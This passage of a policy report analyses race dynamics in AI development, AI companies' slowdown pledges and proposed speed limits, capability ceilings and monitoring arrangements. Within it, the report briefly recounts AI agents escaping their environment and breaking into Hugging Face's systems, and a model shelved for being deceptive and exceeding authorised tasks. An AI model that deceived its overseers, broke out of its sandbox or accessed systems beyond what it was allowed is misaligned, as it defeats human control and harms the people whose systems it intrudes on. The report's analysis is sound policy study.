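In the last row, the restrained developer lowers the risk from 75 to 57 per cent. About 14 of those 18 points come from its own slower research, and about 4 from its rivals' response. The rivals slow a little because each has one serious competitor instead of two, which makes a month's head start worth about a tenth less to them. The restrained developer's own chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 per cent.

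The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's main case lies exactly on this boundary, so slight restraint by one developer has almost no effect on the others. A prize that included permanent control would be much larger, so restraint might then lead the others to slow too, but the developer that slowed first would also give up more.

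A common limit removes this sacrifice, because it delays every developer equally and leaves their chances of winning unchanged. The limit must be binding, because if all three only promised to hold research at 0.06 per cent, each would gain by speeding up again. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since the companies would be agreeing to restrict their work. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

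The ideal limit in the model would allow research only 0.06 per cent of computing power, which would almost halt it and delay the end of the takeoff by more than four years. Gan's calculation counts only the developers' own gains and losses, not those of patients or customers who might benefit from better AI sooner. A limit that delayed the end by at most a year would allow 7.7 per cent and reduce the risk from 75 to 47 per cent, a larger reduction than one developer could achieve by almost stopping its own research.

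### Why more safety work is not enough

Companies might find it easier to agree on more safety work than on a speed limit. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, for example, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan tests a stronger version of this approach by requiring every developer to spend more of its computing power on safety.

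| Computing power spent on safety | Research when developers race | Risk when they race | Risk under a common speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 58.9 per cent | 67.5 per cent | 5.0 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 75 per cent | 53.6 per cent | 4.1 per cent |

Spending five times as much on safety lowers the risk from racing by about 21 percentage points. But as their systems become safer, the developers also race faster, taking the extra computing power from customers. They also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. A 25 per cent improvement in productivity would lower the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the developers kept to the same speed, but with the faster race it falls only to 66 per cent.

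The model probably exaggerates this response because its developers earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so they lose nothing by serving fewer of them. Real companies need that income to pay for their chips. The large difference between the last two columns also reflects Gan's assumption that extra months of safety research steadily reduce the danger. If developers learned little from safety research until they had more capable systems to study, slowing down would help less.

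### Checking that a limit holds

A common limit stops developers from competing for the prize but leaves the prize as large as before, so anyone who secretly broke the limit would still have as much to gain. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), studies a pause between two countries that can monitor each other, at a cost, and respond to cheating. They can sustain the pause if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

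A leader that pauses has some protection at first, because a follower advances partly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer. Catching up therefore takes longer than the size of the gap suggests.

This protection weakens during the pause because both countries keep acquiring chips. In Gan's model of the three developers, the amount of research that a given share of computing power can do doubles each year, so after a three-year pause a secret project could work about eight times as fast as at the start. A project that would have taken eight months at the start of the pause to reach the level at which the leader stopped would then take about one. Inspections every six months would probably catch an eight-month project in time but could easily miss a one-month project.

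Inspectors would therefore have to visit more often the longer the pause lasted, or the countries would have to limit their chips as well as their research. Limiting chips would make the warning time shrink more slowly, but companies also use those chips to serve customers, so a pause that began by restricting only research could end up restricting the rest of the AI business.

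## What developers have promised about slowing down, and on what conditions

No two countries have agreed to a pause of this kind, but AI companies have made promises about slowing down since 2018, and their record is a rough test of the theory. If the theory is right, a company that fears losing the race should avoid promising to slow down alone, be more willing to slow down if its rivals do or under a common rule, and back out of older promises as AGI gets closer.

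### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The oldest and most generous of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

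OpenAI made this promise without asking rivals for any restraint in return. But the promise requires nothing of OpenAI while it is ahead, and if a rival takes the lead, OpenAI decides for itself whether that rival deserves help.

A company can make such a promise more easily if it expects to lose little when a friendly rival wins, a condition known in the race models as low enmity. OpenAI was a young non-profit when it made its promise in 2018. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the promise as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The structure also capped shareholders' returns, which reduced the gain from winning much as a windfall clause would. OpenAI gave up the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

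In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). They don't mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The new principles don't specify what would trigger this cooperation, and they don't require OpenAI to give way to anyone.

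The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company has not formally withdrawn the promise. By September, OpenAI's leaders were talking about the arrival of AGI, and Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-conscious, was at least level with OpenAI. There is no public sign that OpenAI considered whether the promise applied.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic made a different promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced the company's safety procedures. By Anthropic's account, this commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

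Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before competition had made it too damaging to keep, because it expected that to happen. This resembles the way an agreement unravels when the parties know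 which round will be the last.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to taking the second set of measures on its own.

| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its present protections, such as filters on dangerous requests | Make a strong case that neither using nor stealing the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
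| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on its models' capabilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong case that the AI will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Replace the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Run ambitious security research and keep records of all critical development work | Make a strong case that even leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |

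The two lists differ most in the last row, where a lead would also be most valuable. Anthropic will try to improve its security, but it does not promise to stop if the improvements fall short. This row may soon matter, since METR estimated in October that progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI. That estimate is close to Anthropic's threshold, although the two use different baselines.

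Anthropic also made commitments that depend on its competitors. It aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In the assurance game, a hunter should likewise join the stag hunt only if the others will. In an April revision, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, although it was no longer obliged to.

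According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic did announce and explain the change, which is better than quietly ignoring the old rule. But a rival deciding whether to trust an AI company's promise now knows that a leading company rewrote its best-known promise when competition increased.

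By contrast, OpenAI reserved the right in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

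The last condition should prevent an endless downward spiral, because two companies can't each be more careful than the other. It still allows everyone else's safeguards to fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also allowed the company's adoption of some measures to depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic doubted that one company could slow development without help from regulators.

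When companies can't see what their rivals are doing, the OpenAI and Anthropic conditions have opposite effects. OpenAI starts with its stricter safeguards and may relax them only after confirming that a rival has been careless, so uncertainty about rivals keeps those safeguards in place. Anthropic starts with its own plan and adopts the stricter recommendations only once it is confident that others have, so the same uncertainty keeps it from adopting them. The difference may be small in practice, because either company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes.

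### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

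The signatories included senior figures such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But they asked only for the means to slow down, and no company promised to use them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means everyone knows something and knows the others know it too. It is useful in an assurance game, but a company can know that its rivals see the danger without knowing that they will stop.

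The warnings became more urgent after OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment that summer and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Pachocki and also reports the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

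In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a few days later, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Amodei also fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

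The essay proposes three steps, which correspond closely to the three kinds of promise:

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's | Anthropic, alone and at once |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress | All leading companies in democratic countries, with government support |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments and check that they comply | The United States, its allies and their rivals |

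Anthropic promised access for evaluators unconditionally but made no unconditional promise about speed. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that AI needed to slow down. Martin thinks the companies see themselves as in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

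Developers' agreement is weak evidence of what they would do, since both an honest company and one that planned to cheat would call for restraint. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, observed that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to seek the opposite.

A company gives stronger evidence of its intentions by making itself easier to check, because one that planned to cheat would want to avoid this. Anthropic quickly kept its promise to give evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff had employee-like access and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four outside organisations, including METR. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested using evaluators to shorten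 the time in which a company can race undetected. But access doesn't slow a company down, so the promise was easy to keep, and rivals learn only what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

### The White House accord

The companies' first joint commitment after the essay was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia.

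The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other systems, and a second internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outsider should check it again, and a committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

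The accord holds all its signatories to the same terms, but binds them only "morally", in President Trump's word. It creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties or limit on speed, so in Gan's model the race stays as fast as before. No Chinese developer signed it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that at the ceremony the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

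In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, credits the president's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Amodei has a point, because enforcing a speed limit would require outside auditors, and the accord would give each company some. But these auditors report to the company's own board, and rivals would not learn from a passed audit how fast the company was moving, which they would need to know before slowing down themselves.

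The signing shows that six competitors will accept a common rule when they have to give up little to follow it. The rule was weaker than what several of them had supported two weeks earlier, and on the day of the signing OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent.

### Decisions that cost something

A promise is better evidence when a company has to give something up to keep it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it refused to let the American government use its AI for the military without restrictions. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI promptly signed a military contract, as the theory would predict. But some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, Desmarais reports, and Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's that spring. Nobody has shown that the boycott caused this, and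 the dispute was about how customers could use AI, not how fast to develop it. Still, the episode suggests that a company can refuse something its rival accepts without falling behind.

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident. The pause had a limited effect. The company released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and revealed a stronger internal model within days.

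A clearer case came later that month, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly too deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up the release without asking its rivals to do the same, although several were close behind or ahead.

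OpenAI's decision to wait is some evidence against the bleakest models, in which close competitors drop nearly all their precautions. However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want an AI that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The wait was also only a few weeks, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and small leads have decided little so far. The decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if it thought those weeks would decide the race for good.

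Altman also postponed OpenAI's initial public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Martin thinks the stock market strongly discourages companies from slowing down, so staying private could give OpenAI more freedom to be careful. But AI shares fell that week, which made it a poor time to sell. Basu also notes that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Anthropic went public in November. In its leaked prospectus, it had set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei now has to weigh his call for a slower pace against the expectations of shareholders who bought on those terms.

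### A ceiling on capability

The most specific proposal for a common rule came on 30 November 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

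While such a ceiling held, followers could catch up with the leader but nobody could pull away, so coming second would be less dangerous. If each company could pass the ceiling once its safeguards were good enough, the first to finish its safety work would gain the lead, which would give companies a reason to race on safety. But several companies could be level when the ceiling rose. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, knowing that a race is close makes the race more dangerous if a small lead is enough to win, so the ceiling would need to rise in small steps.

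A limit also needs a measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. (When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the reciprocal of their geometric mean.) Perplexity is attractive because one number can track progress over many generations of models.

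Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks. This can make it much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep advancing.

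The exchange moved the discussion from whether to slow down to what to measure, and Anthropic disclosed information that a rival could use for comparison. But neither company has accepted a limit. Even a sincere dispute about measurement can postpone an agreement indefinitely, particularly when each company prefers a measure that would give it more room to grow.

### Antitrust law and the charge of protecting incumbents

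Companies that agreed to slow down might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

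As the suit shows, conditional promises are awkward because "We will slow down if you do" is both the natural thing to say in an assurance game and a way a company might invite its rivals to form a cartel.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right, since a company can test its own models without permission but takes a legal risk if it agrees with rivals on when to release them. Most of the experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for shared safety standards, but it would give less protection to an agreement to limit the speed of development, because private customers can sue even when the government approves.

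Critics also suspect that the leading companies want restraint because it would protect them from newcomers. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or trying to use regulation for its own benefit. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy in August 2026 about a voluntary framework that the government had discussed with OpenAI, Google and other large companies and was keeping private.

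The charge that these measures protect the leading companies fits some of them better than others. An audit that costs every company the same amount is a serious burden for a start-up but not for Google. Anthropic's policy therefore recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. The charge fits a ceiling on capability less well, because a ceiling restricts the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up. But it would also stop a newcomer with a better method from overtaking the established companies, which would keep their customers and chips.

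A measure can protect incumbents and still reduce the danger. In the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a race with fewer competitors is usually safer. The leading companies' self-interest is therefore a reason to examine their proposals closely, but it doesn't show that the proposals wouldn't work.

### Whether China would follow

The American government objects to slowing down mainly because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". If he means this literally, he considers losing to China a permanent, unlimited loss, and almost no risk of catastrophe could justify falling behind.

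The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement.

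A channel for incidents could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but nothing the governments have announced concerns the speed of development, so the talks don't test Bessent's claim that China wouldn't slow down. Rendall and colleagues saw no clear sign that China was racing towards superintelligence, and no one has offered Chinese developers mutual restraint.

The American lead gives the United States some room to slow down first, though less than Amodei's plan needs. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue at their present pace. The lead then lasts 14 months, in which the Americans make seven months' worth of progress, so they gain seven extra months for safety work. If they slow less, the lead lasts longer, but the extra time never exceeds seven months. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two without giving up the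 lead. In May, he estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and a lead of that size would at best cover a one-year delay.

Chinese developers would therefore have to slow down too. They might slow down somewhat without an agreement, because they learn partly by copying American models and would have less to copy. The November restrictions on chips in foreign data centres may also delay them, as Moonshot expects. But if a government slows its own companies while cutting off a rival's chips, the rival may think it is protecting a lead. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote when signing the employees' statement that pacing "works only if it is done internationally", and that doing it badly could make things worse.
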